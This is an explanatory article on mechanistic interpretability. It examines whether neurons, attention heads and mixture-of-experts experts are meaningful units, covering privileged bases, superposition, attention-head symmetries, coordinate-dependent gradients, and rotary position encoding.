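# Attention heads and mixture-of-experts experts as units for interpreting neural networks

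## What makes part of a network a privileged unit

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Its designer builds it from repeated parts: attention heads, neurons and, in many recent models, experts. Training then sets the numbers (the weights) inside those parts, and nobody assigns a part its job. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the network computes from its trained weights, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer compiled software. This requires dividing the network into parts and explaining what each one does. The designer's parts are the obvious candidates, but designers chose them largely because they train well and run fast, so they may not be good units of explanation.

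### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the layers update at each token position. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, then adds its result back through another linear map. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

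Transformers alternate two kinds of layer, and attention layers are the kind that moves information between positions. Each attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel on small vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. At every position, a head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones that sum to one, and uses it to mix the information it copies from them. Code usually stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by a single large matrix, so the layer looks like one piece. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives exactly the same result as multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding each output to the residual stream separately.

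The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear activation function, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a = σ(g)·u, where g and u are two different weighted sums of the stream and σ is the activation function. Because u can have either sign, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

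A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, each with its own neurons. A small learned map, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the k highest-scoring experts, a method called top-k routing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that most open-source frontier models now have this design.

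Neurons, heads and experts are architecture-defined units, meaning parts that the network's design specifies before training begins. Researchers have studied neurons the longest, and the concepts they now apply to heads and experts mostly come from that work.

### Features and privileged bases

An explanation also needs a word for what the parts represent, and the usual one is "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion "central yet elusive". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) loosely define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. They also consider two other definitions. Calling any function of the input a feature would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", and restricting the word to properties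 that humans understand would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network discovered before any chemist did. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, prefers to say that features are whatever independent units a representation decomposes into.

In practice, most researchers treat a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. For example, in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

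The coordinates in which a computer stores word embeddings are a poor choice of directions to interpret, because they can change without affecting the model's output. If we multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, the stored coordinates change but the model gives the same output on every input. A change to the weights with this property is called a reparameterization symmetry. Where one exists, the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones. A privileged basis, by contrast, is a set of coordinates or parts that the computation singles out, so that mixing them would change what the network computes.

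Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose their inputs on some token are (1, −1), a later layer applies weights (3, 1), and there is no activation function yet. The later layer receives 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the inputs to (√2, 0) and the weights to (√2, 2√2). The later layer then receives √2·√2 + 2√2·0, which is still 2. The result stays the same for any input and any angle, so a purely linear layer has no privileged coordinates.

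With ReLU in place, the original inputs (1, −1) become (1, 0), and the later layer receives 3. ReLU leaves the rotated inputs (√2, 0) unchanged, so the later layer still receives 2. The rotation therefore changes what the network computes. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and does not commute with rotation, meaning the order of the two operations matters. Applying ReLU and then rotating turns (1, −1) into roughly (0.71, 0.71), while rotating and then applying ReLU turns it into roughly (1.41, 0).

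Swapping the two neurons along with their weights still doesn't change the network's output, and neither does doubling a neuron's input while halving the weight on its output. ReLU therefore fixes the neurons' directions but not their order or scale.

Olah compares neurons to bytes in computer memory. Processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep one piece of information per byte rather than scatter it over unrelated bits. Similarly, an activation function that acts on one coordinate at a time encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

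The residual stream has no such function acting on it, so rotating it should not change what the model computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They took a trained model whose normalisation step they had made unaffected by rotation, then applied one random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The test loss, about 3.02, barely changed. Yet in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter baseline model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates took extreme values. After ruling out other causes, they suspected the optimizer, Adam, which adjusts weights one coordinate at a time, though they did not claim to have proved it. Training can therefore favour certain coordinates even when the function the network computes does not need them, so extreme values are weaker evidence that the computation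 depends on particular coordinates than finding that a rotation breaks the model.

There is some evidence that the choice of basis matters for explaining a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that preserve a behaviour when every other unit is held at its average value. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all the neurons. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The number of available units is unlikely to be the reason, since the output has fewer coordinates than the layer has neurons.

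### Why a singled-out neuron can still have several meanings

Features can have a reason to line up with individual neurons and still not do so. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and researchers keep finding polysemantic ones. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reviews the evidence, including vision-model neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. That figure probably overstates how common polysemantic neurons are, because a bad explanation can also fail to capture a neuron's activity.

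The leading account of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must take part in representing more than one. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n, so a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions aren't exactly perpendicular, each feature interferes slightly with the others, and the network must tolerate that interference or filter it out.

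Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models* with small networks that compressed five features into two dimensions and recovered them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

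Superposition is useful when features rarely occur together, as an idealised pentagon of feature directions shows. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the two directions farther away. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the same step reduces to zero. The absent feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which the step reduces only to 0.31. The output therefore omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent.

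It need not affect every feature equally. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. In the pentagon each scores 0.4, and five times 0.4 uses up the two dimensions. They then solved for the best allocation in a small model with squared activations. The most important features got a full dimension each, the least important got nothing, and those in between shared. Sharing was worthwhile only for inputs with heavy tails, such as features that are usually zero and occasionally large. On this picture clean and mixed neurons in the same layer are nothing strange. Superposition is not the only possible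 cause of mixed neurons, since two features at right angles to each other would still mix if they sat at 45 degrees to the neurons.

The most recent work suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than their reputation implies. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them with the units of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many rarely active units. They treated the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as two separate units and scored each unit by how distinguishable its activating examples were. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder units on the strongest activations, but clearly worse on examples from the whole range of activation. A neuron that looks monosemantic in its top examples can therefore look polysemantic in a wider sample. The study included no human evaluation, so the result depends on how reliable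 the automated score is.

### Boundary, job and division of labour

The literature on neurons conflates three questions that need separate answers, for heads and experts as well: whether the computation fixes the unit's boundary, whether the unit does one thing, and whether it does that thing alone. The activation function fixes a neuron's boundary. A head's boundary comes from normalising its attention pattern separately from every other head's, and an expert's comes from the router's choice of which experts run. These design features do not determine what the unit learns to do in training.

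A firm boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient for part of a network to have a single function. The neuron that fires on poetry and dice has as firm a boundary as any other neuron, but it does more than one thing. The direction in a word embedding that tracks gender has a single clear meaning, although no coordinate marks it and an invertible change of basis could move it anywhere. Researchers have to find it another way, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

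A unit can also have a narrow job that is only part of a larger task. Language models that wrap text at a fixed width must track the current line's length. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder units that each peak at a particular character position in the line, and seven of them followed the activity of a single neuron. Each of those neurons has a job that is easy to describe, but its peak carries little information about the rest of the line, and information about position is spread across the set. Earlier work similarly traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder units that match those neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

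A neuron can also fail on both counts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no dedicated "red" neuron was found in the layer examined. Three polysemantic neurons are active together, and a transcoder recovers a clean "red" unit only by combining several neurons.

Results are hardest to interpret when one unit appears to produce a behaviour by itself. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the activation of one neuron up or down. In most of the questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. But the neuron was one of four that they grouped under the label "say a capital", within a set of 257 that mattered for the Dallas question. In the same model family, near-perfect circuits for subject-verb agreement needed about 200 neurons. Scaling a unit's activation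 or ablating the unit (removing or replacing its output) can show that a behaviour depends on that unit, but not how many other units contribute.

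## Why the boundary between attention heads is fixed

Most of an attention head's computation is linear. The exception is the softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Each head applies its own softmax, which fixes the head's boundary much as the activation function fixes a neuron's.

### A layer as a sum of heads

Let x_i be the residual stream vector at position i, written as a row of d numbers. Each head has four learned matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V turn x_i into a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector of d_h numbers, where d_h is the width of the head. W_O turns a vector of d_h numbers back into one of d numbers.

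To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at position i and at every earlier position j. It divides these scores by √d_h and applies the softmax to get the attention pattern. It then averages the value vectors using the pattern as weights, and multiplies the average by W_O. The layer adds up the results from all its heads. With a superscript h to label the head, this is

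output_i = Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h · x_j W_V^h W_O^h

A_ij^h = softmax over j of ( x_i W_Q^h (W_K^h)ᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_h )

The four matrices enter these formulas only through two products, which Elhage and colleagues named the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, W_V W_O, determines what it moves from those positions. Both products are d × d matrices with rank at most d_h, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

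Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, its output in the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in the patterns.

A head has a single attention pattern at each position, so it uses the same weights for everything it moves, and this can force errors. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a one-layer model that predicts the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" with the same head. The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". As a result, the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".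 The researchers frequently found such errors in real heads. Two heads could avoid the error, but merging them into one would bring it back. The first head would attend from "in" to "keep" and raise only "mind", and the second would attend from "at" to "keep" and raise only "bay".

### Moving part of one head into another

Suppose a position can attend to two tokens, with vectors x₁ and x₂. The first head has the pattern (0.7, 0.3) and the OV circuit M₁, and the second has the pattern (0.2, 0.8) and the OV circuit M₂. Together they output

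(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂)M₁ + (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)M₂

Now move some matrix C from the second head's OV circuit to the first, so that the circuits become M₁ + C and M₂ − C. Their sum is the same as before, but the output changes by

(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂)C − (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)C = 0.5(x₁ − x₂)C

This is zero only if C maps both tokens to the same vector. If both heads had the pattern (0.7, 0.3), the two terms would cancel for any C.

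Mixing individual coordinates between heads fails for a similar reason. A value coordinate that moves to another head gets averaged with the wrong pattern, and a query or key coordinate that moves changes the scores from which both heads compute their patterns. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 40,320 ways to order the eight coordinates of two heads of width four. Only 1,152 of these keep each head's coordinates together, and the other 39,168 are not symmetries of attention.

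Swapping whole heads within a layer doesn't change the layer's output, because it only changes the order in which the layer adds the heads' outputs. A head's index within its layer therefore carries no information. This matters when merging separately trained models by averaging their weights, since two training runs can put similar heads in different slots. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) pairs heads across models by comparing their QK and OV circuits instead of their slots.

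### The full set of symmetries

Besides reordering its heads, an attention layer allows two changes inside each head. One invertible map can cancel between the queries and keys, and another between the values and the output matrix. For h heads, the group of all these changes is

S_h × (GL(d_h) × GL(d_h))^h

where S_h is the set of permutations of h heads and GL(d_h) is the set of invertible d_h × d_h matrices. Checking that these changes preserve the output takes a line of algebra. It is much harder to show that there are no others, which is what would rule out some cleverer way of redrawing the boundaries between heads.

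*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that settles this for a single layer without positional encoding, provided that all the matrices have full rank and no two heads in the same layer have the same QK circuit. If two layers meet these conditions and give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads, and one can be turned into the other by reordering heads and applying invertible maps inside them.

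A second theorem in the paper helps explain why. It states that heads with distinct QK circuits are linearly independent, meaning that their outputs can sum to zero on every input only if all their OV circuits are zero. If two layers always give the same output, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. Full rank rules out zero OV circuits, so each head in one layer must have the same QK circuit as a head in the other. Heads within a layer have distinct QK circuits, so each head matches exactly one head in the other layer, and the two must have equal OV circuits for the difference to be zero.

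The theorem allows for exceptions, but only within a negligible set of weights defined by polynomial equations. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, call a symmetry group maximal if it accounts for all equivalent weights outside such a set. Their simplest example is the function f(x) = abx. Multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function unchanged, and this covers every equivalent pair unless ab = 0. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into the other. The symmetry group of attention is maximal in this sense. They describe the corresponding question for ReLU networks in general as open, so the theory of heads is more complete than the theory of neurons on this point.

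Most current language models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved a similar theorem for these models. RoPE leaves much less freedom inside the QK circuit, but the number of heads and the boundaries between them are still fixed.

Neither theorem covers a whole model. Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep network, where heads can also combine. When a head in one layer writes information that a head in a later layer moves again, the pair behaves much like a single head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. Virtual heads contributed little in the small two-layer models that Elhage and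 colleagues studied, but they show that a unit of information movement can span more than one head.

### When two heads attend to the same places

The boundary between two heads is fixed only if their QK circuits differ. If the heads always have the same attention pattern, the layer's output depends only on the sum of their OV circuits. We can then move any part of one OV circuit to the other without changing the output, as long as neither circuit's rank exceeds the head's width. For two heads of width 64, the sum can have rank up to 128, and a single head of that width can replace them exactly when the rank is 64 or less.

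A head can always be split in two if the layer has a spare slot. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write this as

head(QK, OV) = head(QK, α·OV) + head(QK, (1 − α)·OV)

which holds for any real number α. With α = 0.3, one copy contributes 30% of the original output and the other 70%. With α = 3, one copy contributes three times the original output and the other contributes minus two times it, and the layer as a whole still behaves exactly as before.

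This is a problem for ablation experiments. In the last example, zeroing the second copy's output triples the original contribution, while zeroing the first copy's output reverses the contribution's sign and doubles its size. Both results depend on α, which has no effect on the intact model. We can't determine from the output alone how much of the contribution to credit to each copy. Elhage and colleagues note a related difficulty with reading weights directly: a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head attends to that token and has the same effect.

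Training is unlikely to produce two heads with exactly equal QK circuits, but similar attention patterns are enough to weaken the boundary. If the patterns in the earlier example were (0.70, 0.30) and (0.68, 0.32), moving C would change the output by 0.02(x₁ − x₂)C, which is 25 times smaller than before. The theorem also requires two layers to agree on every possible input, while a layer in a trained model receives only the vectors that the rest of the model produces. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the term data-dependent symmetry for changes that preserve the output on particular inputs but perhaps not on others. If two heads had different QK circuits but the same patterns on all ordinary text, moving C between them would be such a change, and the boundary between them would exist mathematically without affecting what the model does with that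 text.

If two heads have nearly identical attention patterns on the text of interest, their combined OV circuit is a better object to explain than either circuit alone. It is therefore worth comparing their patterns before treating them as separate units. There is also evidence that some computations involve several heads with different patterns, which is another reason to study heads together.

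### Heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. A layer might have 32 query heads but only eight pairs of key and value matrices, each shared by four query heads. Every query head still has its own W_Q, softmax and block of the output matrix.

This is an ordinary attention layer in which some of the matrices are equal. The theorems on symmetry still apply, because they require distinct QK circuits but not distinct key matrices. Each query head therefore remains a separate unit with respect to attention patterns.

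Sharing keys and values removes some of the freedom to rearrange heads. Four ordinary heads can go in any of 24 orders. If they form two groups of two, we can swap the heads within either group and swap the two groups, which gives only eight orders. A query head can't move to the other group by itself, because its queries would be compared with different keys. If we apply an invertible map to a group's shared keys or values, we also have to cancel it in every head of the group.

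The heads in a group share W_V, so their OV circuits all have the form W_V W_O^h. They extract the same d_h numbers from each token, but can combine them across positions with different attention patterns and write the results to different parts of the residual stream. If two heads in a group have the same attention pattern, one head can always replace them, because the sum of their OV circuits is W_V(W_O¹ + W_O²), whose rank is still at most d_h.

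In such a layer, the query head is therefore the right unit for studying where the layer attends, and the group is the right unit for studying what information the layer can extract from a token. Removing one query head's output leaves the other heads' attention patterns in that layer unchanged. Changing the shared value matrix can affect every head in the group, so this does not test any single head.

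### What a fixed boundary establishes

Almost all weights satisfy the conditions of the theorem, including a network's random weights before training. The heads of an untrained network are therefore as distinct as those of a trained one, although they have not learned to do anything. We can conclude from the fixed boundary that each head is a separate term in the layer's sum, but not that the term has a meaning.

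## Why the coordinates inside a head carry no meaning

A head of width 64 has 64 query coordinates, 64 key coordinates and 64 value coordinates. Unlike neurons, which researchers treat as units, these coordinates have no activation function acting on them one at a time. The head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, and it averages its values before multiplying the result by another matrix. We can therefore mix the coordinates however we like, as long as a matching change elsewhere in the head undoes the mixing. Rotary encoding removes much of this freedom for queries and keys, so the derivation here is for attention without it.

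### Mixing the coordinates and undoing it

Take a head of width two, with the query q = (0, 2) at one position and the key k = (1, 3) at another. Leaving out the division by √d_h, the attention score is 0·1 + 2·3 = 6. Now multiply every query by the matrix

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

which adds the second coordinate to the first. The query becomes (2, 2). To compensate, subtract the first coordinate of every key from its second, so that the key becomes (1, 2). The score is 2·1 + 2·2, which is still 6.

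The same two changes preserve the score of any query and key, because (q₁ + q₂)k₁ + q₂(k₂ − k₁) = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. They also work for any invertible matrix A and any head width, if the keys get the inverse transpose of A:

(Aq)ᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ k = qᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ k = qᵀk

We can build this into the weights by replacing W_Q with W_Q Aᵀ and W_K with W_K A⁻¹. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that any query and key biases must be multiplied by the same matrices. All the scores stay the same, so everything the model computes from them does too.

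For the values, we can replace W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹W_O, where B is any invertible matrix. The head averages the value vectors between these two steps, but it multiplies every coordinate of a vector by the same attention weight, so B and B⁻¹ still cancel. We can choose A and B independently, so a head of width 64 has 2 × 64² = 8,192 independent ways to vary its weights without affecting its output.

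*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists a smaller symmetry for queries and keys, made up only of rotations and reflections. It is smaller because the paper applies the same matrix to both queries and keys, which preserves dot products only if the matrix preserves lengths and angles. If the keys are instead multiplied by the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to the queries, that matrix can be any invertible one.

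These cancellations are exact in algebra but not always on a computer. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that a map that mixes many coordinates can slightly change the results when the computer rounds the new weights to fit their storage format.

### What this rules out

In the example, the two coordinates contributed 0 and 6 to the score before the change, and 2 and 4 after it. Other choices of A give more extreme splits. If A adds t times the second query coordinate to the first, the contributions become 2t and 6 − 2t, which are 200 and −194 when t = 100. The model behaves identically in every case, so we can't determine from its behaviour how much either coordinate contributes.

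Ranking coordinates by the size of their weights fails even without mixing. We can multiply one query coordinate by 100 and divide the matching key coordinate by 100, which leaves the attention scores unchanged but gives that coordinate the largest query weights in the head. Taking the product of the matching query and key weight sizes would cancel the factor of 100, but that product would still change if we mixed coordinates.

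Setting query coordinate 17 to zero removes one piece of the QK circuit, which is the outer product of column 17 of W_Q and column 17 of W_K. In a head of width 64, the 64 such pieces add up to the whole circuit, but the circuit can be split into 64 such pieces in infinitely many ways. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves for products of two full-rank matrices that two coordinate systems give the same pieces only if one is a reordering and rescaling of the other. It also proves that the piece belonging to a given coordinate has a minimum size but no maximum, so deleting a coordinate can change the product by an arbitrarily large amount.

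If ablating coordinate 17 stopped a model from matching quotation marks, that would be evidence about one piece of the QK circuit, which we could describe by the directions it reads from the residual stream. But an equivalent model might have no coordinate that corresponds to that piece, so the result would not be evidence that coordinates are natural parts of the head.

### Gradients that change while the model does not

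A gradient measures how quickly the model's loss changes as a weight changes. Engineers often treat large gradients as a sign that part of a network is important, for example when deciding which heads to remove. Kim tested whether such decisions stay the same after changes that don't affect the model's output.

In the main tests, Kim multiplied a head's query weights by a positive number c and divided its key weights by c, or did the same with its value and output weights. If c = 2, every key is half as long, so a small change to a query weight has half as much effect on the scores. The gradient for the query weights therefore halves, while the gradient for the key weights doubles. Kim used a different c for each head, from 0.125 to 10, and checked that the predictions stayed the same before comparing gradients.

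Across 66 comparisons on fine-tuned text classifiers, the two versions of a layer typically shared only one of the three heads with the largest gradients. In a DistilBERT model, Kim chose the scales to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in a layer, and the model's output scores changed by less than 0.00001.

The largest effect was in an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences with 95.18% accuracy. Kim ranked all the heads in two versions of the model and removed the 22 with the smallest gradients from each. The two sets of removed heads had 18 in common, but accuracy fell to 50.92%, near chance, in the version with the originally trained weights and only to 94.84% in the other. The trained coordinates were therefore not the more trustworthy ones in this case.

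Language models gave similar results under milder changes. Kim kept c between 0.5 and 2 and removed the 15% of GPT-2-large's 720 heads with the largest gradients. The two pruned versions differed by 18.27 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The intact model's perplexity was 45.07.

Even these scales are larger than the imbalances that training produced. In the eight encoder and vision models that Kim measured, rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would have made the paired matrices equal in size. The experiments therefore show that gradient size depends on more than what the model computes, but they don't show that every ranking in ordinary use is badly wrong. Larger rescalings do occur in practice, because some compression methods rescale paired weights before storing them at lower precision.

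These tests compared whole heads, but the argument also applies to the coordinates inside a head. We can rescale each coordinate separately, and Kim proves that doing so can put the coordinates in any order of gradient size, as long as none of their gradients is zero. We can also mix coordinates, which allows even more changes. When Kim applied such changes to factorised classification layers, the average effect of deleting a coordinate ranged from 0.906 to 1.532 times its original value.

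Some measurements don't depend on the choice of coordinates inside a head. Ablating whole heads identified the same top three heads in all 66 comparisons, because it removes the same contribution from either version of the model. Gradients with respect to the model's input also stay the same. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a score that stays the same when coordinates are rescaled but can change when they are mixed. Kim derives a gradient score that no invertible map can change, but it gives one number for a whole product of matrices and doesn't measure individual coordinates.

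### PCA and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can look for structure in queries, keys and values without assuming that the stored coordinates are meaningful. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Both methods penalize reconstruction error, usually measured as the squared distance between the original vectors and their approximations.

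Rotating every value vector in a head doesn't change how well PCA or an SAE can reconstruct the vectors, because rotations preserve distances. We get exactly the same error if we also rotate the directions that PCA found, or the SAE's encoder and decoder directions.

General invertible maps do not preserve distances. Suppose a head's queries vary independently in two coordinates, with a variance of 9 in the first and 1 in the second. PCA limited to one direction keeps the first coordinate and leaves an error of 1. Multiplying the second query coordinate by 10 and dividing the second key coordinate by 10 does not change the model's output, but the query variances become 9 and 100. PCA now keeps the second coordinate instead and leaves an error of 9.

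An SAE has the same weakness. If we apply a map A to the vectors, we can adjust the SAE to find the same features, but each reconstruction error e becomes Ae. A small error in one direction may then count as a large one, so an SAE trained on the new vectors will generally learn different features. A claim that ten components explain 90% of the variance in a head's keys therefore depends partly on the scale at which the model stores them.

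One remedy is to measure errors by their effects. For keys, we can measure the resulting error in the attention scores, averaged over the queries the head actually uses. For values, we can multiply the error by W_O and measure its length in the residual stream. Lengths are more meaningful there because the normalisation before each layer depends on them. The symmetry Li and Shen use for the stream consists of rotations, reflections and a single overall scale, all of which preserve relative distances.

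Comparing directions in two different heads is even less reliable, because each head's coordinates can be changed independently. Two directions that both have the coordinates (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but rotating one head's coordinates by 90 degrees reduces it to 0. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticises an earlier study for comparing heads by cosine similarity. The earlier study used random unit vectors as a baseline, which also depends on the coordinates.

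### What stays the same

The table groups common measurements by which changes leave them the same. A rotation here means either rotating a head's queries and keys together, or rotating its values and undoing that rotation in W_O.

| Measurement | After a rotation inside the head | After any invertible map inside the head |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of a query, key or value | can change | can change |
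| Length of a query, or angle between two keys | same | can change |
| Lowest PCA or SAE reconstruction error | same | can change |
| Attention scores and attention patterns | same | same |
| QK and OV circuits | same | same |
| Subspaces of the residual stream that the head reads from and writes to | same | same |

An invertible map A inside a head doesn't change the subspaces the head reads from and writes to, because it only recombines the directions that span them. The columns of W_Q are directions in the residual stream, and W_Q Aᵀ has different columns that span the same subspace. Each head reads from three subspaces, one each for queries, keys and values, and writes to one. We can compare these subspaces between heads as long as the method doesn't depend on which columns we use to span them.

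For full-rank matrices, the QK and OV circuits determine everything else on the list that depends only on the weights. Kim shows that if two pairs of full-rank matrices have the same product, some invertible map turns one pair into the other. So any property of W_Q and W_K that stays the same under every such map depends only on their product. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares this to physics, where theories often have fewer observable quantities than parameters. It uses such invariants to characterise heads without running the model on data.

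McCormick (2025) describes a head without mentioning queries, keys or values, calling the vector that the OV circuit produces from each token a "message".

Attention patterns leave slightly more freedom in the choice of keys than attention scores do, because adding a constant to all the scores at a query position doesn't change the softmax output. Adding the same vector to every key adds such a constant at each query position, so the zero point of the keys is as arbitrary as their coordinates. The sign of a key coordinate therefore means nothing by itself.

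### Could training still favour some coordinates?

Plain gradient descent gives no reason to expect training to favor particular axes inside a head, although the extreme values in the residual stream suggest that it could. If we rotate a head's queries and keys before training, the gradients rotate with them, and so does every later step. When the initial weights come from independent normal distributions of equal variance, every rotated starting point is equally likely, and so is every rotated version of the trained head. No set of axes is then favored on average over training runs.

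Optimizers such as Adam adjust each weight separately, so this argument does not hold for them. Kim compared one step of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on two equivalent versions of a RoBERTa layer that differed only in scale. The changes to the product of the value and output matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.676, and one was about 3.5 times as large as the other. The optimizer's step therefore depends on the coordinates, but Kim did not test whether features line up with them.

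We could test whether features align with the stored coordinates by checking whether these coordinates are easier to interpret than randomly rotated ones. If they were, they would be a useful place to look for features. They still wouldn't be part of how the model works, since we could remove the alignment after training by applying a random invertible map, without changing any of the model's outputs.

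## Design and training choices that give a head preferred coordinates

We can mix the coordinates inside a plain head without changing what the head computes, because its queries, keys and values pass only through matrix products and weighted averages. Most current models also rotate queries and keys according to position, and some normalise them or multiply the head's output by gates. Each of these steps restricts how we can mix the coordinates.

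### Rotary position encoding

RoPE splits the coordinates of every query and key into pairs and rotates each pair as a point in a plane. At position t, pair j turns by an angle tθⱼ. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on their positions only through the offset between them. Usually θⱼ = 10000^(−2(j−1)/d_h) radians, so the first pair turns by one radian per position and the last by far less.

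A head of width four has two pairs of coordinates. Suppose the pairs turn by 90 and 60 degrees per position, the query is (1, 0, 2, 0), and the key is (3, 0, 1, 0). When the query and key are at the same position, the pairs contribute 3 and 2, so the score is 5. When they are one position apart, these contributions are multiplied by the cosines of 90 and 60 degrees, which are 0 and 1/2, so the score is 0 + 1 = 1.

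Suppose we now add the query's third coordinate to its first and subtract the key's first coordinate from its third. Without RoPE, this would not change the score. The query becomes (3, 0, 2, 0) and the key becomes (3, 0, −2, 0). With RoPE, the score at offset zero is still 9 − 4 = 5, but the score one position apart changes from 1 to −2.

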